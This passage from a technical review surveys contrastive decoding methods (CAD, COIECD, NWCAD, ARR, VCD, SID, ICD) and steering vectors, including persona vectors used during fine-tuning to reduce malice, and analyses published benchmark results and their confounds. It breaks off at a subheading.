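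The second run also slows generation, from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds per token in Xu's test on one graphics card. Processing the two runs together would avoid some of the delay but use more memory. When the document is long, the total computation less than doubles because the second run does not have to process the document.

Results on longer answers are mixed. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of short factual claims and asked it to write answers from them. For ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the claims came from retrieved Wikipedia passages. For the other two tests, a larger model generated and checked the claims.

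| Test | Ordinary | CAD | PIC-LM (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA: correct answers included (%) | 52.5 | 56.2 | 61.5 |
| People born in a given place: claims that are true (%) | 65.9 | 63.6 | 86.0 |
| QAMParI: questions with several answers (F1) | 13.5 | 17.5 | 22.6 |

CAD's loss on birthplaces is well within the margin of error. PIC-LM, which He and colleagues trained from the same model, did better on all three tests, and its training also used degraded inputs. They deleted some claims at random and had a fine-tuned model write a new response from the shorter list. The original response was the chosen one in DPO pairs whose prompt contained the full list, and the new response was chosen when the prompt contained the shorter list. A general preference for fuller answers therefore can't satisfy all the pairs. Part of the gain may come from the supervised training that preceded DPO, so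 the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on these pairs.

### When the document adds nothing or is wrong

The close equivalent of Case B in text is when a model already knows the answer and the document only confirms it. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, split the Natural Questions dataset by whether the model's remembered answer agreed with the document. The figures are the percentage of exactly correct answers, and COIECD is their proposed fix.

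| Model and questions | Ordinary | CAD | COIECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, memory agrees | 73.1 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, memory conflicts | 38.5 | 40.5 | 39.9 |
| FLAN-T5-3B, memory agrees | 52.2 | 35.7 | 52.4 |
| FLAN-T5-3B, memory conflicts | 45.2 | 39.3 | 48.4 |

For LLaMA-2, CAD gained two points where there was a conflict and lost more than five where there was none. COIECD removed most of that loss.

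COIECD is based on the idea that in natural text each token's surprise, −log *p*, stays within a narrow band, so a token outside the band may indicate a conflict. At the recommended settings, tokens inside the band keep the model's ordinary score given the document, and tokens outside it get the CAD score at α = 1.

The published formula is simpler than this description suggests, because the entropy cancels out. To find the band, the formula subtracts the entropy of the no-document prediction from every token's surprise and then applies a softmax, and subtracting the same amount from every token doesn't change a softmax. Apart from some extremely unlikely tokens, the result then depends on how many tokens have more than a quarter of the top token's probability, given the document. If only the top token does, it keeps its ordinary score, but if several do, CAD applies to all of them. COIECD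 therefore protects answers from CAD when the model gives them confidently with the document, whether or not there is a conflict.

A wrong document causes a different problem. Jiang and colleagues asked for the capital of France and supplied a text that named Lyon. Without the text the models answered "Paris", and with it they answered "Lyon" even under ordinary decoding. Subtraction can only make this worse. Under CAD, the log of the odds of "Paris" against "Lyon" is

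$$(1+\alpha)\log\frac{p_{\text{full}}(\text{Paris})}{p_{\text{full}}(\text{Lyon})} - \alpha\log\frac{p_{\text{deg}}(\text{Paris})}{p_{\text{deg}}(\text{Lyon})}.$$

The first logarithm is negative and the second is positive, so every increase in α favours "Lyon".

### Choosing between the two runs

Two methods from 2026 let the decoder move back towards the prediction made without the document. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) uses thresholds to choose a prediction for each token. It measures disagreement between the two predictions by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from their midpoint.

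1. If the divergence is at most 0.3 and the top token without the document leads the next by at least 0.30, use the prediction without the document.
2. Otherwise, if the top token with the document leads by at least 0.05, use the prediction with the document.
3. Otherwise, use a contrastive method such as CAD.

If the first condition holds at every token, the answer is exactly what the model would have written without the document, which helps only if that answer was right. Raising the divergence threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of correct answers preserved when the document was misleading from 78.6% to 94.4%, but it reduced how often the model used helpful documents correctly from 90.2% to 45.5%.

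By exact match, the method (NWCAD) beats ordinary decoding by wide margins. On school mathematics problems with tables, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 18.4% to 36.0%. Much of this seems to come from the wording of the answers. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same model's answers by their meaning, most of the advantage disappeared:

| Documents | None given (%) | Ordinary (%) | CAD (%) | NWCAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
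| Restate the answer | 57.8 | 89.6 | 75.6 | 90.0 |
| Misleading | 40.8 | 51.3 | 32.5 | 52.2 |
| Correct an error in memory | 24.3 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Altered (NQ-Swap) | 4.5 | 62.2 | 64.0 | 67.0 |
| Natural Questions | 38.0 | 79.2 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| Tables for mathematics | 11.9 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 54.4 |

NWCAD avoids CAD's losses, but so does ordinary decoding. The contrastive step contributes little to NWCAD's results. NWCAD uses it for only 1% to 2% of tokens, and a version without it scored almost the same on a small sample.

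Small choices about format can also change how much subtraction appears to lower scores. For LLaMA-2-13B on Natural Questions, Yuan and colleagues report 46.5% with ordinary decoding and 46.8% with CAD, while Jiang and colleagues report 46.5% and 30.4%. Different prompts or stopping rules may explain the gap. In one of Tao and Agrawal's tests, forcing a related contrastive method to write at least five tokens lowered Ministral-3-8B's exact-match score from 63.2% to 22.2%.

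Jiang and colleagues' method, adaptive regime routing (ARR), keeps the CAD formula but allows α to be negative. A negative α mixes in the no-document prediction instead of subtracting it. The size of α is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. α is positive if the model's top token is more probable with the document than without it, and negative otherwise.

To test it, they asked each model about each fact in three different wordings, without a document, and kept the facts the model got right every time or wrong every time. They then supplied a correct or an altered document. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

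| Model and decoding | Document right, memory wrong | Document wrong, memory right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAD | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, ARR | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAD | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARR | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

ARR recovers some of the answers that a wrong document would otherwise overturn, but most are still wrong. It can also reduce accuracy when the document is reliable. On Natural Questions, where the documents contain the answer, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 60.4% to 48.4%.

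Applying these rules to the invented bananas shows the difficulty. The table gives the probability of the correct answer under each rule. For the COIECD row, we assume the three listed answers are part of a full vocabulary.

| Rule | Case A: green | Case B: yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| COIECD | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| ARR | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| NWCAD | 0.05 | 0.85 |

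The model is more confident without the photograph than with it in both cases, so ARR moves towards the blind response and NWCAD switches to it completely. This is right for the ripe banana but wrong for the green one. CAD and COIECD make the opposite error.

The tests differ in which answer a decoder should give. NQ-Swap and the wrong-document test of Jiang and colleagues both replace a true answer with another of the same type, but NQ-Swap counts the replacement as correct, while Jiang and colleagues count the remembered answer. A model could make identical predictions on both tests, so a rule that uses only those predictions can't determine which answer is wanted. The engineer has to supply that information, for example by subtracting only when the documents come from a source known to be more reliable than the model's memory.

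## Whether visual contrastive decoding reduces hallucination

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) subtracts a model's predictions on a noisy image from its predictions on the original. If noise mainly favours invented objects, this should remove them and leave real objects alone. Leng and colleagues argue that noise makes a model rely more on its language prior and on which objects usually appear together. They found that noise made models more likely to invent objects that are common in COCO, a widely used photo collection, or that often appear alongside a dining table.

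### How researchers count invented objects

Much of the evidence comes from POPE, a benchmark that Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. It has six questions about each of 500 photographs, such as "Is there a car in the image?", and half of the questions are about objects that aren't in the photograph. These absent objects are chosen at random in the "random" version, are common objects in the "popular" version, and are objects that often appear with the ones in the photograph in the "adversarial" version.

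A model's score depends partly on how readily it says "Yes". The original LLaVA almost never missed a real object, but it answered "Yes" to at least 95% of the questions and got only 51% to 54% of them right.

CHAIR measures invented objects in free descriptions. A program looks for words that name any of COCO's 80 object types and compares them with a list of what each photograph contains. It reports two rates:

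$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{mentions of all objects}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{descriptions with an absent object}}{\text{all descriptions}}.$$

These rates are sensitive to the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its answers got longer and CHAIR<sub>I</sub> rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

### The original gains

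Leng and colleagues report that VCD raised POPE accuracy by up to 5.8 points. For LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, most of the improvement came from recognising more of the objects that were present. On adversarial questions about COCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.9%. The published precision and recall imply that it recognised 83.3% of the present objects, up from 72.8%, but also that it hallucinated more, answering "Yes" for 21.5% of the absent objects, up from 14.8%.

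InstructBLIP did improve as intended. Its false "Yes" rate on the same questions fell from 27.3% to 20.3%. However, all these comparisons are with sampling, where the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so part of the gain could come from making that draw less random.

### A shift towards "Yes"

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* compares VCD with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The first two columns below are the published results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last two can be calculated from them because half the objects asked about are present and nearly every answer is "Yes" or "No".

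| Questions and decoding | Correct (%) | "Yes" answers (%) | "Yes" to present objects (%) | "Yes" to absent objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random: photograph | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| COCO random: noisy image | 76.7 | 28.2 | 54.9 | 1.5 |
| COCO random: VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| GQA adversarial: photograph | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| GQA adversarial: noisy image | 71.5 | 41.3 | 62.8 | 19.8 |
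| GQA adversarial: VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |

On these questions, the model overlooked more real objects when the photograph was noisy, and invented slightly fewer, than when it was clear. The noisy run therefore leans towards "No", and subtracting it pushes the final answer towards "Yes". This raises accuracy on the COCO questions, where the model said "Yes" too rarely, and lowers accuracy on the GQA questions, where the model already said "Yes" too often.

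To test this explanation, the researchers tried two methods that have nothing to do with hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on COCO.

| Method | Random (%) | Popular (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
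| VCD | 88.6 | 86.2 | 81.9 |
| SID | 87.9 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Added prompt | 87.6 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Forced "Yes" | 89.6 | 87.3 | 83.6 |

Forcing "Yes" beat VCD on all three sets. Both methods failed on the adversarial GQA questions, where forcing "Yes" lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 76.4%.

### The plausibility constraint on its own

VCD's plausibility constraint, which removes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, also makes sampling less random. In one example from *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, a model is asked about a cell phone that isn't in the image, and it assigns a probability of 91.2% to "No" and 8.8% to "Yes". Plain sampling gives the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The constraint removes "Yes" because its probability is below the 9.1% cutoff, so the model always answers this question correctly.

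The researchers then used the constraint without the subtraction. Averaged over the three kinds of question, this gave LLaVA-1.5-7B about three quarters of VCD's gain over sampling on GQA and 60% of it on COCO. The shift towards "Yes" may explain much of the rest of the gain on COCO. Greedy decoding still scored higher on COCO (85.5%) than VCD with sampling (84.9%).

Adding subtraction to greedy decoding increased hallucination in free-form descriptions. CHAIR<sub>S</sub> rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID.

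Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with two newer models in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the image.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
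| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

VCD includes the constraint but did worse than the constraint alone on all three models, so the subtraction made the descriptions less accurate here.

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the subtraction with random noise of similar size, while keeping the constraint. On LLaVA, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> was 51.4% with noise matched to VCD and 51.5% with noise matched to SID, so the noise did at least as well as the subtraction it replaced. But the noise matched to VCD was weak, with a standard deviation of 0.38 on the raw scores. It may have changed few word choices, in which case this control may mostly repeat the constraint-only test.

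### Does the correction depend on the error?

A correction that removes hallucinations should affect invented objects differently from real ones. Bendre and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 9,000 POPE questions. They kept only the "Yes" answers, which included about 260 hallucinations and 3,453 correct answers. For each one, they measured how far the subtraction moved the log-odds of "Yes" against "No".

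The summary measure was the *AUC*, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a stronger push away from "Yes" than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 would be perfect separation.

| Method | AUC | Average shift, hallucinations | Average shift, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
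| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "Yes". SID also pushed hallucinations towards "Yes" on average, though less strongly than it pushed correct answers. ICD pushed hallucinations towards "No" on average, but by far too little to change most answers, since "Yes" typically led "No" by 3.16.

Whether an answer was a hallucination explained less than 1% of the variation in VCD's shifts and less than 3% of the variation in ICD's and SID's. These percentages add little to the AUCs because only 7% of the answers were hallucinations. With groups this unequal, an AUC of 0.69 would correspond to about 3% of the variation if the shifts followed a bell curve.

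The runs on degraded inputs may explain the weak separation, since the subtraction largely cancels information that both runs contain. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could still largely detect whether an object was present when the input was degraded, with an AUC of 0.78 for VCD, 0.80 for SID and 0.94 for ICD, which leaves the image intact.

#### The sensitivity control

An AUC near 0.5 could mean that VCD's correction is unrelated to hallucination, or that the test is too crude to detect the relationship. Bendre and colleagues ran the test on artificial corrections to find out which. The first lowered "Yes" most when a classifier judged the object absent. Its AUC was about 0.89, so the test can detect a selective correction.

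They then added a small amount of selective correction to VCD's shifts and increased it until the test detected it, at 0.15 log-odds, or about 4% of VCD's average shift. If even 10% of VCD's shift had targeted hallucinations, the test would almost certainly have detected it. The near-chance result is therefore good evidence that VCD's correction was not selective, at least for this model and these questions.

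Another control replaced each method's shifts with their average, so that every question received the same shift. This raised VCD's accuracy from 85.0% to 86.5% and SID's from 85.9% to 86.4%, but lowered ICD's by 0.1 points. For VCD and SID, the differences in shift between questions, which should have carried the information from the image, made the answers less accurate.

### CONCOR

A yes/no test mixes two things, how well a method separates real objects from invented ones and how far it pushes every answer towards "Yes". Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, removed the second with multiple-choice questions. Each of 2,000 photographs came with five objects, of which one was present. For the present object *g* and the set *H* of absent ones, their measure is

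$$\Delta_g - \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\Delta_h, \quad \text{where } \Delta_y = \ell_{\text{full}}(y) - \ell_{\text{deg}}(y).$$

This equals the log-ratio of the right option minus the average log-ratio of the wrong ones, so a change that affects all five options equally cancels out. The researchers computed it before applying the plausibility constraint.

They also tested AvisC, whose second run keeps only the image tokens that attract unusually high attention. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which got 71.1% right without subtraction.

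| Method | Average margin | Questions with a positive margin (%) | Correct, α = 1 (%) | Correct, α = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) corrected 62 wrong answers but made 100 right ones wrong, and a stronger subtraction made the results worse. This agrees with both earlier studies. SID corrected 288 answers and made 81 right ones wrong, which looks much better than its results elsewhere.

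The disagreement about SID is smaller than it seems. Chen and colleagues and Bendre and colleagues both rank SID above ICD, and ICD above VCD, at separating real from invented objects. SID generally pushes models towards answering "Yes", which hides this advantage on POPE but cancels out in multiple choice. In all three models that Bendre and colleagues tested, SID also raised the scores of real objects more, on average, than those of invented ones among the likely next words in descriptions.

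ICD's advantage depends on the model. It lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7% on the 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP and from 21.8% to 12.8% on the 13-billion-parameter version.

A positive margin also doesn't prove that a method corrects the model's ranking of the options. If the degraded run ranks the options in the same order as the full run, with gaps half as wide, the subtraction at α = 1 makes every gap 1.5 times as wide. The margin is then positive whenever the model already ranks the right option first, and sampling picks the top option more often, but the greedy answer never changes. CONCOR's accuracies all come from sampling, so some of the gains may again come from near-greedy decoding. Wider gaps are unlikely to be the whole explanation for SID. On the answers it corrected, SID lowered the strongest wrong option and barely changed the weaker ones, whereas widening the gaps would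 have favoured the strongest wrong option over the weaker ones.

A method could choose well between options and still write inaccurate descriptions. On AMBER, 48.0% of descriptions contained a hallucination with AvisC, compared with 46.4% under ordinary sampling and 39.0% with SID. Chen and colleagues attribute AvisC's result partly to the text it writes early in a description. When they had the ordinary model continue AvisC's openings instead of its own, its hallucination rate rose from 21.3% to 23.3%.

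### When a particular image change helps

Results from Lee and colleagues suggest why the best degradation differs between models. The table shows POPE accuracy on two of their tests.

| Image in the second run | InstructBLIP, adversarial (%) | LLaVA-1.5, random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 75.2 | 83.2 |
| Noise | 77.9 | 86.3 |
| No image | 80.2 | 87.1 |
| Shrunk and enlarged | 80.1 | 87.9 |
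| Object from the question added | 82.9 | 83.2 |

The LLaVA baseline of 83.2% is close to the sampling result from Leng and colleagues and well below the 87.1% reached elsewhere with greedy decoding. The gains over the top row therefore probably include the effect of the constraint. The differences between kinds of image are more informative than these gains.

Adding the object worked best for InstructBLIP and didn't help LLaVA, probably because the two models make different kinds of errors. The edit mainly discourages false "Yes" answers, which InstructBLIP gave often. LLaVA's errors on the random questions were mostly missed objects, which this edit can't fix.

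### What this means for training negatives

A degraded image can make a model less certain in general without producing the error an engineer wants to remove. Suppose the engineer makes preference pairs from the adversarial GQA questions, choosing the model's answer to the photograph and rejecting its answer to the noisy image. In 1,000 questions about absent objects, the model says "Yes" 231 times with the photograph and 198 times with noise. If the engineer drops pairs whose two answers match, the pairs that wrongly prefer "Yes" outnumber those that rightly prefer "No" by 33. In 1,000 questions about present objects, the pairs that prefer "Yes" are ahead by 221, so training on both sets would mostly teach the model to say "Yes".

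On other questions, some models in Hong and Quan's experiments invented answers about pure noise more than half the time. An edited image that contains the object the question asks about is also more likely than noise to produce a false "Yes".

These studies tested only changes to decoding, so they do not by themselves show that training on such negatives fails. Contrastive decoding applies the same subtraction to every question, whereas an engineer can discard bad pairs before training, and the trained model may generalise from the rest. But training results need the same controls. Training with SeVa raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score by 0.8 points, while Bendre and colleagues raised the same model's accuracy by 1.4 points just by adding one constant, tuned on the test questions, to the log-odds of every "Yes".

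## Steering vectors from paired prompts

Contrastive decoding compares two runs of the model at every token, using their final scores. A steering vector moves the comparison inside the model, to its activations, and makes it only once, in advance. Each layer of the model adds to the activations before the next layer reads them. The recipe has four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the answer flatters the user.
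2. Run the model on every prompt and record the activations at one chosen layer and token position.
3. Subtract the two recordings in each pair, and average the differences over all pairs.
4. When the model runs on a new prompt, add a multiple of that average to its activations at the same layer.

In symbols,

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a_L(x_i^+) - a_L(x_i^-)\big], \qquad a_L \leftarrow a_L + \lambda v,$$

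where *a*<sub>L</sub>(*x*) is the recording at layer *L* for prompt *x*, and *N* is the number of pairs. A positive λ should bring out whatever the *x*<sup>+</sup> prompts have and the *x*<sup>−</sup> prompts lack, and a negative λ should suppress it.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used a single pair of prompts and called the method *activation addition*. GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, continued "I hate you because" with an insult. After they added the difference between its activations on "Love" and "Hate", it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

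Any one pair has many quirks of wording, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question, with "A" at the end of one copy and "B" at the end of the other, and they recorded the activations at that letter. The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer matching each behaviour on 50 new questions.

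| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy (flattering agreement) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Most of the vectors increased the target behavior when added and reduced it when subtracted, but adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy. Larger multipliers made the model's longer answers worse, so the researchers kept λ small.

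### Pairs with a degraded input

Both prompts in these pairs contain the whole question, so neither is degraded. Turner and colleagues did use a missing context in another experiment, subtracting the activations for blank text from those for the word "weddings". Adding the difference at the best layer made more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations mention weddings, compared with about 2% normally.

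Subtracting an opposite prompt removes more from a steering vector than subtracting blank text does. "Love" and "Hate" are both short words for strong feelings, and subtracting one from the other removes what they share, while subtracting blank text leaves it in. When Turner and colleagues steered with "Love" minus blank text, the model's continuation of "I hate you because" stayed abusive. This is only one example, at one layer and strength.

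With images, some methods subtract the activations for a noisy or masked picture from those for the original. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) splits this difference into a part related to hallucination and everything else the damage changed. Its method replaces random damage with a learned change to the image tokens, meant to provoke hallucination and alter as little else as possible.

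In *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) reverse the sign, steering the model *towards* its activations for degraded images. Their method, VTI (visual and textual intervention), masks a few random patches in each of several copies of an image. It averages the activations over the copies and subtracts those for the intact image to get the steering vector. They had found that about 15% of a model's visual features change a lot under mild noise. Averaging features over many noisy copies reduced hallucination, although noise without averaging increased it. The vector is meant to reproduce the effect of averaging without the extra runs.

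They computed the vector from 50 examples and kept only the main direction the examples shared. VTI also adds a text vector, the difference between accurate captions and versions into which a GPT model had written false details. On POPE, the yes/no test of object recognition, LLaVA-1.5 gave these results:

| Decoding | Correct (%) | "Yes" to present objects (%) | "Yes" to absent objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
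| Ordinary | 79.8 | 78 | 18 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 82.3 | 89 | 24 |
| VTI | 86.5 | 82 | 9 |

The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores, which is possible because half the objects are present. Visual contrastive decoding again shifted the model towards "Yes", whereas with VTI the model recognised more real objects and invented fewer. The size of the gain is less certain because the 79.8% baseline looks low. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, the same model averaged 85.5% on the COCO questions with greedy decoding alone. Liu and colleagues also searched for the best strength of each vector, and these scores combine the effects of both vectors.

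### What else the average contains

Averaging removes a difference only if it points one way in some pairs and the opposite way in others. Suppose a model has just two activations, and the behaviour contributes (2, 0) to every difference. The answer letter contributes (0, 3) when the wanted answer is "A" and (0, −3) when it is "B". If every wanted answer is "A", the averaged vector is (2, 3). If 70% are "A" and 30% are "B", the second component is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2, so the vector is (2, 1.2). With an even split, it is (2, 0).

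Suppose also that each unit of the first number raises the wanted answer's score by 1 relative to the other answer, and each unit of the second does the same for "A" relative to "B". Adding the vector then has these effects on new questions:

| Pairs in which "A" is wanted | Vector | Effect when "A" is wanted | Effect when "B" is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (2, 3) | +5.0 | −1.0 |
| 70% | (2, 1.2) | +3.2 | +0.8 |
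| 50% | (2, 0) | +2.0 | +2.0 |

The vector from unbalanced pairs steers the model the wrong way on half the new questions. But if the test has equal numbers of "A" and "B" questions, the average effect is +2 in every row, so an experimenter who reports only averages would miss the problem.

Real activations do contain a large letter component. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their recorded activations by letter, but they could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, the separation by behaviour was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

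An engineer can easily balance answer letters by putting the wanted answer under "B" half the time. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task as other ways in which paired prompts often differ. If the wanted answers are always longer, length contributes the same amount to every pair, and averaging doesn't remove it. Degraded inputs make a consistent difference of this kind unavoidable. An engineer can't balance the noise by putting it in the intact photograph half the time, because the noise defines the pair.

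### How often steering goes the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested the multiple-choice method on 40 datasets, each about one behaviour, with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They varied λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the score of the wanted answer minus that of the other answer. The slope of this difference against λ is a question's *steerability*. A negative slope means the vector makes the wanted answer less likely.

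Steerability varied widely between behaviours and between questions about the same behaviour. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect (a negative slope) on nearly half the questions, which a positive average can hide.

Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the wanted answer, but the letter still explained part of the variation. Models were easier to steer when the wanted answer had a particular letter, which was "B" for accepting correction and "A" for a dataset about self-awareness. In datasets with yes/no answers, whether the wanted answer was yes or no also mattered. The invented example is too simple to produce the letter effect, because its balanced vector moves both kinds of question equally. In a real model, the later layers may respond differently to the same vector depending on the letter, even when the pairs are balanced. In many datasets,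 the letter and the yes/no answer left much of the variation unexplained.

Tan and colleagues also took vectors from ordinary prompts and applied them to prompts with instructions to show more or less of the behaviour. Most still worked, though less well on average, particularly in Qwen. They transferred best when the model already behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt. This limits their usefulness, since people generally want steering to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

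*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better prompts would help by comparing seven ways of writing the pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of these datasets. The pairs could include the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or some combination. All seven worked on average, and none was clearly best. Steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

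Vectors from the same questions but different prompt types often pointed in quite different directions. Their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise does not explain these differences, because repeating the procedure for one prompt type with 200 or more pairs gave almost the same vector each time.

Two geometric measurements, which an engineer can check before steering, predicted success. Steering worked better when the activation differences from individual pairs pointed in roughly the same direction as their average, and when the activations for wanted and unwanted answers formed separate clusters along that direction.

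But neither measurement shows what the pairs agree about. In the invented example with only "A" answers, every difference is (2, 3), so agreement is perfect. With an even split, each difference is (2, 3) or (2, −3), and its cosine similarity with the average is only 0.55, so the contaminated vector from the "A"-only pairs scores better. The measurements by Braun and colleagues can help predict whether a vector will have a strong, consistent effect, but they are informative about the intended behaviour only if the pairs are balanced.

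### Different vectors with similar effects

If a vector changes behaviour as intended, it is tempting to conclude that it is the model's internal direction for honesty or politeness. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't establish this. For small λ, the change in the model's output scores is approximately λ*Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes how the scores respond to each activation. If some other vector *u* satisfies *Ju* = 0, then

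$$J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv,$$

so *v* and *v* + *u* have the same effect to this approximation. Any multiple of *u* works too, which gives infinitely many vectors that no test of the outputs can tell apart.

The argument requires such a *u* to exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not measure *J* directly, but they infer that *u* exists because the activations vary mostly along a few directions. They added random perpendicular directions to vectors for five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Classifier scores for each trait in the output differed by an average of about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, which researchers usually treat as negligible.

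Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved the raw next-token scores 85% to 105% as far as steering did on Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far on Llama. These perpendicular vectors therefore did affect the output, but not in a way the trait classifiers detected. In one comparison, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 also received similar classifier scores, so the classifier may not have been very sensitive.

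The mathematical point stands, but the experiments by Venkatesh and Kurapath mainly support the more practical point that two vectors can get the same score on the target trait and still change the rest of the output differently.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Steering vectors can also shape what a model learns. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced *persona vectors* for traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The model answers a set of questions under instructions to show the trait and again under instructions to avoid it. RLCD also uses opposing instructions to create its preference pairs. A judge model discards answers that don't follow the instructions. The persona vector is the difference between the two sets' average activations, taken over all answer tokens.

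One use is to subtract the vector while the model runs. In *preventative steering*, engineers instead add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Suppose fitting the training data requires an activation of 3 along the trait's direction, and the model starts at 0. If the vector supplies 2, the weights only have to learn the remaining 1. If it supplies 5, the weights have to learn −2, so removing the vector leaves the model showing less of the trait than before training.

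Grant, Gillioz and colleagues tested this in *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on openly malicious advice. GPT-4.1-mini then rated the model's answers to 20 other questions for malice, from 0 to 100.

| Strength of the vector during training | Malice afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

At a strength of 2, a random vector of the same length left 98% of the malice in place, and the sycophancy vector left 95%. The protection therefore depended on the vector's direction, not merely on disturbing the model during training.

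The researchers also measured the direction in which training pushed the activations. It pushed them towards malice without steering and away from it with the vector. This agrees with the arithmetic above, as does the training loss. The loss fell slightly at low strengths but rose above its unsteered level at a strength of 2, while the protection kept improving. Evidently the vector was supplying more of the trait than was needed to fit the data. Steering also worked on a model that was already malicious. Its malice score ended up 61 points lower than after the same further training without steering.

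The push along this one direction only partly explains the result. When Grant and colleagues removed that push from the training signal in a shorter run, steering still worked, though the malice score rose from 23.6 to 43.2.

#### What steering during training also changes

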